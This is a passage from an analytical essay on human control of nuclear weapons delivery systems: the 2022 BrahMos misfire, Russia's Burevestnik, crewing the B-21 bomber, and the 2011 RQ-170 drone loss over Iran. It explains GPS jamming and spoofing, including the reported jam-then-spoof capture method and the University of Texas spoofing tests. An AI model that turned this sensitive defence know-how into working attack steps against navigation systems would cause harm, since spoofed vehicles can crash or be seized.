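The official inquiry heard 16 witnesses, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*, and found that three officers had departed from standard procedures. It did not blame a malfunction. The air force dismissed all three officers that August, Kadidal (2022) reported for the defence publisher Janes. One of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in court. In its reply, the air force said that the missile's "combat connectors" had stayed plugged into a junction box, according to Negi (2024) in *What Caused Accidental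 Firing Of BrahMos Missile That Landed In Pakistan*. These connectors presumably carry the firing signal, and the crew should have disconnected them.

Some Pakistani analysts don't accept that this was an accident. Kazmi argues that the details show the launch was either inadvertent, meaning caused by carelessness, or deliberate. Calling it inadvertent is largely a dispute about words, since the inquiry more or less found carelessness. No public evidence supports a deliberate launch, and an exercise with inspectors watching would be an odd time for one.

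People were in the loop here, and they caused the failure. A trained crew was in charge of the launcher and senior officers were responsible for the crew, yet the missile launched although nobody with the authority to fire it had decided to do so. This suggests that having people present isn't enough to keep a weapon under control. It doesn't show that a machine would have done better, because people would have had to set up the machine too.

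A recall link would probably have been useless once the missile was in the air, because the crew would have had only a few minutes to understand what had happened, find someone with the authority to destroy the missile and send the order. The damage was limited because the missile carried no warhead. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that India's government later told the court that the misfire could have led to a "warlike situation".

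India could still have telephoned Pakistan within minutes to say that the launch was a mistake and the missile carried no warhead. That call might have been more useful than any device on board. A weapon that flies for hours gives its owners more time to make such a call, if they know they have lost control of it.

### Burevestnik

Burevestnik is a Russian cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. Putin announced it in March 2018, in the same speech as Poseidon, and it too would carry a nuclear warhead. Hecla and Kemp (2026), in *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, measured the missile from Russian defence ministry videos, using a fire extinguisher and a pallet jack in the factory scenes for scale. They conclude that it is about 9.5 metres long, flies below the speed of sound and could stay in the air for days or weeks.

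Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, said that a Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025. His figures imply an average speed of about 930 km/h, roughly that of an airliner, which is at least consistent with the MIT estimate. Norwegian officials confirmed the test and said that the missile had flown much longer than before, but they did not give a distance or time.

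In May 2026 Putin said that work on Burevestnik and Poseidon was in its final stage (TASS, *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*). *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that by 24 August two aircraft that track test missiles had arrived on Novaya Zemlya and several ships had taken up positions around it. One observer quoted in the article warned that this might be only a rehearsal. No report of a completed test in 2026 or of a deployment has followed.

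There is little public evidence of AI in Burevestnik, though more than for Poseidon. In January 2026 Polovinkin, the Krylov centre's scientific director, said that the missile's control systems use AI to process terrain maps and the starry sky, according to TASS's *Burevestnik cruise missile processes large stock of data with AI*. But Krylov is a shipbuilding institute, and the missile was developed by Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratory. Polovinkin also didn't say what kind of AI he meant. The Snark navigated by the stars in the 1950s without a learned model, and terrain matching doesn't need one either. His remark is therefore decent evidence that Burevestnik uses star tracking and terrain matching, but weak evidence that it depends on a learned model.

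Whatever software it runs, Burevestnik needs outside references to correct its position in flight. Over 15 hours, a good aircraft inertial unit would drift by about 28 kilometres, too far for the "guaranteed accuracy" that Gerasimov claims against highly protected targets. The corrections could come from stars, terrain or satellites. Unlike Poseidon, Burevestnik stays within reach of satellite signals throughout its journey, but Russia hasn't said whether it carries a receiver for them.

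Who chooses the route matters more for human control. Hecla and Kemp cite informal remarks by people close to the Russian military that the missile may adjust its own path in response to enemy countermeasures. In a 2019 article that Alberque translated in *The 9M730 Burevestnik Nears Readiness*, the Russian analyst Alexander Leonkov wrote that the missile would manoeuvre around any air defence zones it detected. If that is right, the missile's software chooses at least part of the route to a target that people have chosen. Nobody has demonstrated this in public. The October 2025 flight included turns and climbs, but Gerasimov called them "prescribed" manoeuvres, which suggests that people had planned them.

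Russia has not described any recall link or any way to disarm the warhead in flight. The aircraft around Novaya Zemlya can collect data from a test missile, which suggests that test missiles transmit, but a wartime missile might have no transmitter at all. Physics allows a link but makes it awkward. The distance over which two antennas can "see" each other past the curve of the Earth is roughly

$$d \approx 4.1\left(\sqrt{h_1}+\sqrt{h_2}\right)\ \text{kilometres},$$

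where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are their heights in metres. For a missile at 50 metres and an antenna on a 10-metre mast, $d$ is about 42 kilometres. Flying low hides the missile from enemy radar, and for the same reason it hides the missile from its owners' ground stations. An aircraft at 10,000 metres could reach it from about 440 kilometres away. Over an ocean the practical choices are a satellite or slow long-wave radio, which follows the curve of the Earth.

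### What a ballistic missile doesn't do

A defender of such weapons can argue that none of this is new, because nobody can steer or recall a Minuteman after launch either. People who accept that have no reason to object to a weapon just because it has no crew.

The objection is sound for a missile like BrahMos, whose flight of a few minutes leaves so little time for second thoughts that being able to act on them would make almost no difference. The comparison does not hold for Burevestnik, most obviously because its claimed test flight lasted about 30 times as long as a ballistic missile's journey between continents. If Russia launched a ballistic missile on a false warning, it would probably explode before anybody had sorted out the mistake. After a Burevestnik launch, the officers might know within an hour that no attack had taken place and still have most of a day before the missile arrived.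 A working recall link would make Burevestnik much safer than a ballistic missile, but without one the extra hours would be useful only for warning the target.

The people targeted don't get those hours unless someone warns them. According to CSIS's *Russia’s Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, a ground radar can detect a low-flying cruise missile only at around 40 kilometres, which leaves them just over two minutes.

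Once a ballistic missile's engines stop, gravity sets most of its path, so radar operators and the people who fired it can soon work out roughly where it will land. A cruise missile can turn at any point, and if it chooses its own route around air defences, even its owners won't know which countries it will cross. An error can also take it much farther off course than a ballistic missile. A cruise missile that can fly 14,000 kilometres could come down anywhere on nearly four fifths of the Earth's surface.

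A nuclear-powered missile could take off and patrol before anyone decides whether to use it, while a ballistic missile stays in its silo until that decision. The United States once planned a similar weapon, SLAM. A brief from the Hertie School in Berlin says this nuclear-powered missile could in theory have circled over the Pacific until it received an order to attack. The government cancelled it before its first flight. Putin said after the October 2025 test that Russia still had to work out how it would use Burevestnik, so outsiders cannot tell whether it plans patrols.

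A patrol has an advantage for human control because a missile in the air, like a Poseidon waiting on the seabed, would let leaders keep the decision to attack open. Crewed bombers have long offered the same option. But an uncrewed missile on patrol needs a radio link to receive the attack order and a safe way to end the flight if the order never comes. The alternative is to set the time of the attack before take-off. Hecla and Kemp note that Burevestnik could loiter and then strike at a predetermined time, and Putin has praised its ability to hit on schedule. If the time is set in advance, the decision to attack is final at launch, however long the missile then circles.

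Patrols would also release radioactive gas. Hecla and Kemp estimate that the reactor produces about 4.3 megawatts of heat in level flight and releases more than 5 terabecquerels of gas per megawatt-hour. A day in the air would release over 500 terabecquerels, and monitoring stations might detect some of it.

The remaining difference is the chance of losing the weapon. Silo missiles can have accidents, but they don't go missing while on standby. A missile on patrol could come down on any day of its flight, possibly in another country, with a reactor and a warhead inside. Burevestnik's record is not reassuring. Hecla and Kemp cite reports of more than a dozen failed launches before 2020. Alberque recounts that one missile crashed two minutes into a test in November 2017 and that Russia had to recover the wreckage from the Barents Sea.

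In August 2019 an explosion at a test site on the White Sea killed five nuclear engineers and two service members, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*. The Russian nuclear company Rosatom said that rocket fuel had caught fire. Hecla and Kemp think instead that the reactor of a crashed missile started a chain reaction while a team was recovering it, and short-lived fission products in the air over a nearby city support this explanation. A foreign team that found such a missile in a forest would know much less about what it was touching than those engineers, who were working off their own coast with their own missile. The foreign team might also learn a good deal about how Russia builds such weapons, since whoever controls the crash site can examine the wreck first.

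### A recall link is also a way in

As with Poseidon, a receiver that lets the owners stop the missile also lets an enemy try to impersonate them. Guessing the code is hopeless if the designers are competent. Suppose an order must include a 64-bit code, which has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ possible values. An enemy who tried a thousand codes a second throughout a 15-hour flight would make 54 million guesses and have about three chances in a trillion of success. Designers can also make each code work only once, so that recording a genuine order and replaying it achieves nothing. An enemy would do better to steal the codes, bribe someone who holds them or find a flaw in the receiver's software. Any of these could work against every missile of the same type at once.

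An enemy doesn't need a code to jam a missile's communications. Jamming can't forge an order, but it can block a real one. The designers then have to choose, as Poseidon's designers do, what the missile does when it loses contact. If it keeps flying, it may carry out a mistaken attack, but if it shuts itself down, an enemy can defeat the whole force by jamming.

The danger also depends on which orders the missile accepts. If the link can only destroy the missile, the worst a forger can do is waste it. A link that can change the target is far more useful to a commander whose plans have changed, but a forger could use it to send a nuclear weapon to a city its owners never chose. A link that reports back would tell the owners where the missile is and whether it has received the order, but its transmissions could help an enemy find it. For stopping mistakes, the safest choice is probably a receiver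 that accepts a single order to destroy or disarm, with its own battery and antenna so that it doesn't fail along with everything else, as the Snark's did. Locks on the warhead could provide further protection.

The United States puts destruct devices on the missiles it tests, to protect people under the flight path, but leaves them off the missiles it keeps on alert. This makes sense to military planners because a forged destruct order could destroy the force when it is most needed, though people living under the flight path would welcome that failure. Russia has less reason than most missile owners to want a command link to Burevestnik. Leonkov describes it as a retaliatory weapon that flies after the ballistic missiles have struck, to destroy whatever they left standing, and by then there might be nobody in Moscow to send a recall order.

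## Should the nuclear bomber keep its crew? The B-21

A bomber can fly towards its target for hours and still return with its weapons aboard, which no ballistic missile can do. Commanders can recall it by radio, or the crew can decide to turn back. The B-21 Raider, a stealth bomber that the US Air Force wants in service in 2027, may one day be able to fly without a crew.

### Two pilots, for now

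The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *B-21 Raider* describes the aircraft as nuclear-capable and "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations". This option dates from the start of the programme. TWZ's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities* cites a heavily redacted Pentagon audit from September 2015, in which one of the few legible requirements is that the bomber be able to fly with or without a crew. Carr's *B-21* quotes Randall Walden, whose office ran the programme, as saying in September 2016 that the bomber was manned, "with the option to do unmanned in the future".

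The U.S. Air Force announced on 9 July 2026, in *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*, that the bomber would fly with two pilots. The alternative was one pilot and one weapon systems officer, a specialist in sensors and weapons, according to Trevithick's *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* (2026). Both options put two people in the cockpit, so the decision wasn't about uncrewed flight, and the Air Force gave no nuclear reason for it. Three weeks later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026), the service was concentrating on two-pilot flights, although officials had reportedly said that the aircraft could fly without a crew. New Atlas' *B-21 Raider stealth bomber aces major milestone*, published in 2026 after a test aircraft released a conventional weapon, also mentions uncrewed flight as an option for future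 missions.

The B-21's nuclear role is more settled. The Air Force plans to arm it with nuclear bombs and a new nuclear cruise missile, the LRSO, and Congress has set deadlines for certifying the missile on the aircraft. But the Air Force has not publicly ruled out an uncrewed, nuclear-armed B-21. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) points out that the generals' dislike of the idea was not official policy. The July 2026 announcement did not make it official policy either.

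The generals have expressed that dislike. In May 2009 the Air Force's then chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, said that a new bomber should be able to carry nuclear weapons, "and that means it probably should be manned", according to Government Executive's *Air force chief is wary of pilotless bomber* (2009). Lieutenant General Dave Deptula accepted that a nuclear-armed drone was possible but asked "why would you?", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In 2016 General Robin Rand, the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the bombers, said "I like the man in the loop", especially for nuclear missions. Depp and Scharre take his remark to mean that a nuclear-armed B-21 would always have a crew, though Rand did not say so.

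Lieutenant General James Kowalski, who held the same command before Rand, felt less strongly. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as "not particularly vested either way" but unconvinced that removing the pilot would offer any significant advantage. A future commander who saw an advantage could support removing the pilot without breaking any published rule.

### What people in the cockpit can do

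Hagerott argues for keeping a crew in *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*. A decision to start a nuclear war should proceed at human speed, with two or three people in the cockpit who hold verified orders from the White House, "not a hackable computer". Nobody can reprogram the crew by radio, and they can check the order, notice when equipment isn't working correctly and turn back.

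Checking the order is the weakest of these reasons. A computer can compare codes at least as reliably as a tired pilot can. A crew might notice that a correctly coded order makes no sense, such as one to bomb an ally's city, but crews train to obey genuine orders and usually know less about the crisis than headquarters does. If the president orders an attack because of a false warning, the codes will be correct, so checking them won't reveal the mistake.

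A crew is better placed to notice faults, though much of what they see comes through computers. Hagerott's own example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019 because their pilots could not overcome a dive commanded by the software. The B-21 may rely on software even more. TWZ infers from the one-pilot proposal that the aircraft is highly automated, and speculates that an AI "co-pilot" might advise the crew whether to attack a threat, jam it or avoid it. A crew used to following such advice would be less likely to catch a bad recommendation. Crews also get tired. On the B-2, the current stealth bomber, one pilot can sleep on a cot while the other flies, so only one person is watching for part of a long mission.

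The strongest argument for a crew is that it can turn back without outside help. If every radio fails, two people can still follow a standing rule to go home, pick another airfield if theirs is gone, and guard the weapons after an emergency landing. Horowitz and colleagues also point out that someone on board could disable a compromised system or physically disconnect it.

A B-21 crew's control over a weapon ends when it leaves the aircraft. That applies to the LRSO missile, of which the Air Force plans to buy 1,087. Hagerott's proposal to shorten the range of nuclear missiles would reduce the distance they fly outside the crew's control, but the bomber would have to fly closer to enemy air defences.

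### An empty bomber can still come home

In *Unmanned and nuclear* (Armed Forces Journal, 2009), Adam Lowther, a researcher at an Air Force institute, proposed replacing the nuclear bombers with a drone based on the X-47B, an experimental Navy aircraft. The drone would carry two nuclear bombs, and Lowther put its price at $150 million, compared with about $1 billion for the crewed bomber then planned. It could use shorter runways, which would let commanders spread the force over more airfields, and it could fly through radiation that might kill a pilot.

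Lowther also argued that operators would have more control over the drone than over the hundreds of ballistic missiles the United States already trusts. They could recall the drone at any time before it released its weapons, redirect it if the target moved, or have it circle if they lost track of the target. They can do none of this with a ballistic missile.

The cost argument hardly applies to the B-21, since its buyers are already paying for a cockpit. The control argument does apply, as long as the radio works:

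| Point of control | B-21 with a crew | Uncrewed, radio working | Uncrewed, radio lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch decision | President orders the attack, crew checks the order | President orders the attack, computer checks the order | No new order can arrive |
| Arming | Crew | Remote operator or computer | Computer, unless it needs a code from outside |
| Course | Crew | Remote operator or computer | Computer |
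| Recall | Radio order, or the crew's own decision | Radio order | Only a return that someone programmed in advance |

Commanders have far more control over an uncrewed bomber, as long as its radio works, than over a Minuteman that has been launched. Lowther's critics thought supervision from the ground was not enough, because a pilot on board can adapt to surprises and feels more accountable. Lowther grants that these worries have some merit but spends little time on them, and never discusses what the bomber would do if it lost contact.

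Lost contact is fairly easy to plan for with a bomber, unlike with Poseidon or Burevestnik. Designers can program the aircraft to return to base if it receives no signal. If it turns back unnecessarily, it wastes one flight and can take off again the next day. But the rule works only if the aircraft can follow it. Depp and Scharre recall that in 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from southern Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost contact. In 2011 Iran obtained a far more advanced American drone after its operators lost contact with it.

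### Why a state might choose one anyway

Endurance is the main military attraction. Horowitz and colleagues write that B-2 crews have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have already managed 80. With refuelling in the air, a drone could stay up for several days, until something like its engine oil ran out. A government that feared a surprise attack on its airfields could keep part of its force out of reach, close to its targets and visible to an enemy it wanted to warn. (People can sometimes keep going much longer. The record for a refuelled aircraft is 64 days, which two men set in a small Cessna in 1958.)

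Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt their forces would survive a first strike to accept more risk of accidents, because these states have the most to gain from weapons that are hard to destroy on the ground. Some weaker nuclear powers might also see drones as a cheap substitute for long-range bombers, though cheap ones are easier to shoot down. In 2012 a Russian air force general said Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

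A ruler who fears a coup has a different motive for automating. With more automation, fewer officers need to handle nuclear weapons, and the ruler can choose those few for loyalty. Hagerott trusts the crew more than the computer, but this ruler worries that the crew might think for themselves.

Horowitz and colleagues argue that a government sending nuclear-armed drones on patrol would in effect hand the decision to start a nuclear war to radio links and software. That is too strong for a drone that returns home when it loses contact, because lost contact alone could not make it attack. The argument is much stronger against a drone instructed to attack when it loses contact. A government that expects an enemy to destroy its headquarters and transmitters has a reason to give that instruction, since otherwise their destruction would send the whole force home. The states most tempted by uncrewed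 bombers may therefore also be the least willing to program them safely.

As with Poseidon, removing the radio would not keep out malicious code, because an enemy could plant it through the computers technicians use to service the aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues also describe an unlikely but very bad case in which a third party takes over one country's drone and uses it to attack another country, setting the two against each other.

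Patrols are risky even if the software works correctly. Suppose a state keeps ten nuclear-armed drones in the air at all times, and they crash once in every 100,000 flight hours, which would be a good record for a large military drone. Ten aircraft fly 87,600 hours a year, so the state should expect to lose one, with its warheads, about every 14 months. Crews don't remove this danger. The United States kept crewed, nuclear-armed B-52s in the air for years and stopped in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered plutonium. Drones would make it easier to resume such patrols because they have no crew who need sleep.

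### Six missiles to Barksdale

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with 12 cruise missiles under its wings. The Air Force was retiring the missiles, and all of them should have carried dummy warheads. The crew did not know that six carried nuclear warheads.

The Air Force's investigation found that people had skipped several checks. Ground staff at Minot took the wrong rack of six missiles out of storage and did not verify what was in it. The bomber then stood on the airfield overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. Before take-off, the crew's radar navigator inspected only the missiles under the other wing, which really were dummies. Nobody realised the mistake until a ground crew at Barksdale examined the missiles that evening, by which time six nuclear warheads had been out of proper custody for about a day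 and a half.

The defence secretary, Robert Gates, later fired the civilian head of the Air Force and its top general over this incident and an earlier one in which the military had shipped nuclear fuses to Taiwan as helicopter batteries. According to Armed Forces Journal, the reviews that followed helped bring about Global Strike Command, whose generals have since wanted pilots in the nuclear bomber.

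The incident weakens one part of the case for a crew. Hagerott expects trained people on the spot to notice silent failures, but several trained people missed this one, including an officer whose job was to check. They expected dummy warheads, and the paperwork also listed dummies. A machine that read a tag on each warhead and compared it with the flight's papers might well have prevented the mistake.

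But the aircrew never received an order to attack, so we can't judge from their failure how well a crew would check one. They also kept control of the aircraft throughout and landed where they meant to. An uncrewed bomber would have carried the same missiles, and if it had come down on the way, nobody aboard could have reported where it was. People also eventually found the mistake, when the ground crew at Barksdale looked at the missiles.

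TWZ suggests several uses for an uncrewed B-21, including non-combat flights between bases, which look like the safest place to start. But the Minot flight was also a non-combat flight between bases. If ground staff repeated that mistake, the Air Force could put nuclear weapons on an uncrewed aircraft without anyone having decided to.

### Could states agree not to build them?

Depp and Scharre want the United States to declare that it will not put nuclear weapons on any uncrewed vehicle that can return, and then to seek agreements with other nuclear powers. Missiles would still be allowed. They argue that a government that launches a missile has decided to attack, whereas it can send out a drone before deciding and must then trust the drone for as long as it stays out. As a precedent, they mention that the United States has renounced anti-satellite weapons that create debris. Hagerott also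 calls for talks with Russia and China on controlling computerised devices, especially nuclear-armed ones.

A declaration would barely constrain the United States, since its generals want a crew anyway. Depp and Scharre acknowledge that officials are reluctant to give up a capability they might need later. Another objection is that the danger they describe doesn't depend on whether the vehicle can land. A Burevestnik on patrol, or a Poseidon waiting on the seabed for a signal, would also be out of human hands before anyone had decided to attack. A state could escape the ban by building a drone that can't come back, which would be worse. A better ban would cover any uncrewed vehicle that carries a nuclear weapon away from its guards before anyone has ordered its use.

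The hardest objection is verification, though inspectors have some experience with bombers. Under its arms treaties with Moscow, the United States converted its B-1B bombers and some of its B-52s to carry only conventional weapons, and Russian inspectors could examine the results. A new treaty could likewise let inspectors confirm that a drone has no fittings for nuclear weapons. However, such conversions can be reversed, and Congress gave the Air Force permission to make the converted B-52s nuclear again even before the last of those treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

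This method would not work for the B-21, which is supposed to have nuclear fittings. A permitted flight would differ from a forbidden one only in the software and in whether two people were aboard. Designers could run the weapon-release circuit through a switch that only someone in the cockpit can close, and an inspector could trace the wire. But the Air Force would have to let Russian or Chinese inspectors into its most secret bomber, which is hard to imagine.

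## A drone lost over Iran in 2011 and the weakness of satellite navigation

A drone programmed to fly home when it loses contact can do so only if its computer has the drone's correct location. Iran says it exploited this dependence in 2011 to capture an American stealth drone almost undamaged. The United States says the drone broke down.

The drone was an RQ-170 Sentinel, a bat-winged aircraft that can fly at 50,000 feet. Shane and Sanger reported in the New York Times article *Drone Crash in Iran Reveals Secret U.S. Surveillance Effort* (2011) that the CIA often sent such drones over Iran to map suspected nuclear sites. Operators lost contact with the Sentinel on 29 November, according to Government Executive's *Officials* (2011). Iran announced the capture on 4 December, and four days later state television showed the aircraft with banners hiding its landing gear.

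### What each side says happened

Iran's account changed quickly. Some early reports said its forces had shot the drone down. The Fars news agency then quoted a military official who said an electronic warfare unit had taken control of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011).

The usually repeated account comes from one unnamed Iranian engineer, quoted on 15 December in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that specialists jammed the drone's radio link, which put it on autopilot, and then sent it false GPS signals. According to him, the drone landed in Iran while its computer showed it arriving at its base in Afghanistan, and the landing damaged its underside because the two places differed in altitude by a few metres.

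American officials gave less detail. A Pentagon spokesman said there was no sign of "hostile activity of any kind", according to ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011). After the engineer's story came out, an unnamed official insisted in the News Tribune that "the Iranians had nothing to do with it". The CIA investigated for ten weeks. Officials familiar with the review said in Fox News' *US data in Iranian hands after downed drone* that one of the drone's three main data streams had started sending bad information to its operator, who may then have landed the aircraft by mistake. The investigators could not reproduce the fault.

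Both governments had reasons not to be fully truthful, since Iran wanted to look capable and the United States would not have wanted to reveal a weakness. Government Executive noted that officials saw no evidence of hacking, but it wasn't clear how they would know.

The drone was programmed to return to base if it lost its link, and officials took its failure to return as a sign that it had malfunctioned, according to the International Business Times. That failure rules out simple jamming of the link, but it is also consistent with the engineer's account, in which the drone was following that program with a false position.

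Outside experts mostly doubted that Iran had hijacked the drone. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, Dennis Gormley of the University of Pittsburgh doubted that Iran's air defences could have found a stealth drone. John Bumgarner, of a think tank on cyber warfare, pointed out that the drone used encrypted GPS signals. An aviation website answered Gormley's objection by saying that Iran had recently acquired a Russian system that might have picked up the drone's transmissions. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought the hijacking possible, but only with Russian or Chinese help. The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011) said that Iranian jamming probably broke the radio link and Iran had some part in the loss.

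The engineer reportedly said that his team chose a landing place with the same altitude as the drone's base and the same latitude or longitude, so that they had to falsify only one coordinate. Photographers had seen Sentinels at Kandahar in Afghanistan, and Iran said it had recovered this one near Kashmar. Both places are a little over 1,000 metres above sea level, which fits his account, but Kashmar is almost four degrees north and more than seven degrees west of Kandahar. His account could be correct only if the drone had a different base or landed somewhere else.

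Nobody has settled how the drone was lost. The Aviationist's *Iran's RQ-170 Clone Destroyed in US Strikes* (2026) still gives both explanations. Iran has since built copies of the drone, and in April 2026 the US military released a video of a strike that apparently destroyed one, though the target may have been a decoy.

### Hagerott's use of the case

Hagerott states as fact in *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* that relatively primitive spoofing or hacking of the GPS signal brought the drone down. The footnote cites only Shane and Sanger's story of 7 December, which came out eight days before the engineer's claim. The story doesn't mention GPS, and in it American officials call Iran's hacking claims fanciful.

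Hagerott also asks whether a human pilot would have let the aircraft turn west into Iranian airspace. A pilot on the same mission would have flown there too, because the CIA had sent the drone into Iran on purpose.

The case does support a more modest worry about control. If the American account is right, the United States lost an advanced aircraft without any attack, the drone failed to return home as programmed, and investigators could not reproduce the fault in ten weeks. Some of the drone's software was supposed to corrupt itself if it stopped receiving the right signals, but Government Executive reported that officials did not know which programs had survived. They considered sending commandos to recover the wreck or a missile to destroy it, and decided against both. If the drone had carried a nuclear warhead, they would have had the same two options and been under far more pressure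 to use one.

### Faint signals

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up. Each one's signal is about as strong towards the Earth as that of a 500-watt transmitter broadcasting equally in all directions. At a distance $r$ that power $P$ spreads over a sphere, so the strength at the ground is

$$S=\frac{P}{4\pi r^2}\approx\frac{500}{4\pi\,(2\times10^{7})^2}\approx 10^{-13}\ \text{watts per square metre}.$$

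A transmitter of the same power 20 kilometres away is a thousand times closer, so its signal arrives a million times stronger.

Jamming uses that advantage to drown out the satellite signals with noise. The receiver stops producing a position, so the failure is obvious. Spoofing imitates the satellite signals, so the receiver keeps producing positions that look normal but are wrong. Civil signals are easier to spoof because they carry no proof of their origin and most devices accept whatever they receive, as an official explained in *GPS Interference*, the minutes of a briefing by the FAA, the American aviation regulator.

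Military GPS signals follow a secret pattern that an enemy can't predict and so has great difficulty forging, as Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*. Encryption doesn't prevent jamming, though, and it no longer protects a jammed receiver that switches to civil signals as a backup. Some experts have suggested that this happened to the Sentinel. The Christian Science Monitor mentioned a leaked Air Force report from April 2011 that described ways to spoof even the encrypted signals.

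Stronger satellite signals would also make jamming harder. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a planned commercial network in low orbit with signals about 1,000 times as strong as those of GPS. Because a jammer's signal weakens with the square of distance, this would cut the jammer's range by a factor of about 32.

The other main defence is an inertial unit, which radio signals cannot affect. An alarm can warn of a problem when the unit's position and the satellite position differ by more than the unit's normal drift can explain. The designer has to set the threshold above the expected drift, perhaps at three times that amount, to avoid constant false alarms. If the unit drifts at a rate $v$, a false signal can shift the position by about $3vt$ after time $t$ without triggering the alarm. Over a 15-hour flight, that is 83 kilometres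 with a good aircraft unit and 3.5 kilometres with a marine-grade one.

This works only if the inertial unit runs independently. Many navigation systems continually correct the inertial unit with satellite positions, so false positions would also corrupt the reference needed to detect them.

The check also gives reason to doubt Iran's story. Kashmar is about 800 kilometres from Kandahar. After ten hours in the air, a good aircraft inertial unit would have drifted by less than 20 kilometres, so the gap between the inertial and satellite positions should have been obvious. For the engineer to be right, the drone must have accepted forged signals and also lacked an effective check. That is possible, since the United States has never published how the Sentinel navigates, but the need for both failures makes a malfunction more likely.

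### Two tests from Texas

Iran's claim led a group at the University of Texas to test how hard it would be to spoof a drone that relied on civil GPS. They ran the test on 19 June 2012 at the White Sands range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012, *Drone Hack*). They used a five-foot, ten-pound drone of a type used by police. While it hovered 60 feet above the ground, they broadcast false signals from a hilltop 620 metres away, and its receiver accepted them. When the signals indicated that the drone was climbing, its autopilot flew it downwards, and a safety pilot had to stop it from going out of control.

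The drone measured its height with an altimeter, not GPS, and the altimeter should have exposed the error. But the drone's software took its vertical speed from GPS and combined it with the altimeter's readings into one estimate. A second sensor is a poor safeguard when the software combines its readings with false ones without first comparing them.

The researchers controlled the drone in all three dimensions only briefly, and they needed to know its true position to within about a metre throughout. They wrote that it is easy to crash a drone this way but hard to steer it precisely. They also thought Iran's claim about the Sentinel was "highly questionable", because its military signals would have been extremely difficult to forge. The test therefore shows that Iran's method can work on a cheap civilian drone, but provides little evidence about whether it worked on the Sentinel.

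A month later Todd Humphreys, who led the group, testified to Congress. He said that no defence against spoofing is foolproof, but that reasonable and affordable defences would make it much harder (Humphreys 2012, *Taking It to the House*).

The second test involved a 65-metre yacht, the White Rose of Drachs. The owners' side had invited the team aboard for a voyage from Monaco to Rhodes in June 2013, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013). About 30 miles off Italy, the team's false signals led the yacht hundreds of yards off course. Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course* reports that no alarm sounded and the bridge displays did not show the change. As in the first test, the receiver was a civil one, and the researchers were aboard the yacht, an advantage an attacker could not rely on having.

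Bhatti and Humphreys explain why a crew might miss such an attack. A ship's compass and speed log give an independent estimate of its position, but ocean currents move the ship too. Small differences between this estimate and the GPS position are therefore normal, and a slow enough deception looks like the effect of a current. Ships also carry a second GPS receiver in case the first fails, but this does not help because both receive the same false signals.

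Their paper describes an accident that involved no attack. In June 1995 the cable to the GPS antenna of the cruise liner Royal Majesty came loose shortly after the ship left Bermuda. The GPS unit switched to estimating its position from compass and speed, and the crew didn't notice. By the time the ship neared Nantucket, it was 31 kilometres off course. Officers misidentified one buoy, ignored the absence of another, and kept trusting the display even after a lookout reported discoloured water. The liner ran aground minutes later. GPS had been reliable for so long that trained officers disregarded what they could see, much as the crew of the USS Guardian would in 2013.

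### Interference in wartime

When Bhatti and Humphreys wrote their paper, nobody had confirmed a malicious spoofing attack. Armed forces now interfere with satellite navigation every day. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a guide from CANSO, an association of air traffic control organisations, cites a rise from 300 incidents a day in January 2024 to more than 3,000 that August. Airliners are affected because they fly near wars where forces jam signals, not because they are targets. Catherine Mignone's *Navigating Without GPS* (Belfer Center, 2026) reports that Iranian interference affected over a thousand commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz and the Red Sea in a single day in March 2026.

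The American regulator's 2026 guide for pilots, part of which appears in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*, lists mistrust of cockpit systems and slow or wrong responses to alerts among the effects of interference with satellite navigation. A pilot who has seen many false warnings may dismiss a real one.

Mignone cites Ukrainian assessments from 2024 that Russian interference had harmed the performance of two American guided weapons, the Excalibur artillery shell and a long-range version of the JDAM bomb. The Washington Post, which reported on the assessments, said fewer than 10% of Excalibur shells were hitting their targets before Ukraine stopped using them.

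These failures don't apply directly to nuclear weapons, because a conventional weapon has to land almost exactly on its target. The US Air Force says that an ordinary JDAM bomb lands within about 5 metres of its target with GPS and within about 30 metres on inertial guidance alone. A bomb that lands 30 metres from a vehicle has missed it, but the difference hardly matters for a nuclear warhead that flattens buildings kilometres away.

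How long the jamming lasts matters more. If an enemy jams a nuclear cruise missile only for its last ten minutes, a missile with a good aircraft inertial unit drifts about 300 metres further off course. It would have to fly without satellites for several hours before it drifted far enough for a city to escape destruction.

### How much do nuclear weapons depend on satellites?

Fetter and Sankaran list the parts of nuclear forces that use satellite navigation: mobile missile launchers, submarines, ships, aircraft and mobile command posts. Most of these have people aboard. Fetter and Sankaran add that a missile with inertial guidance may still get its starting position from satellites.

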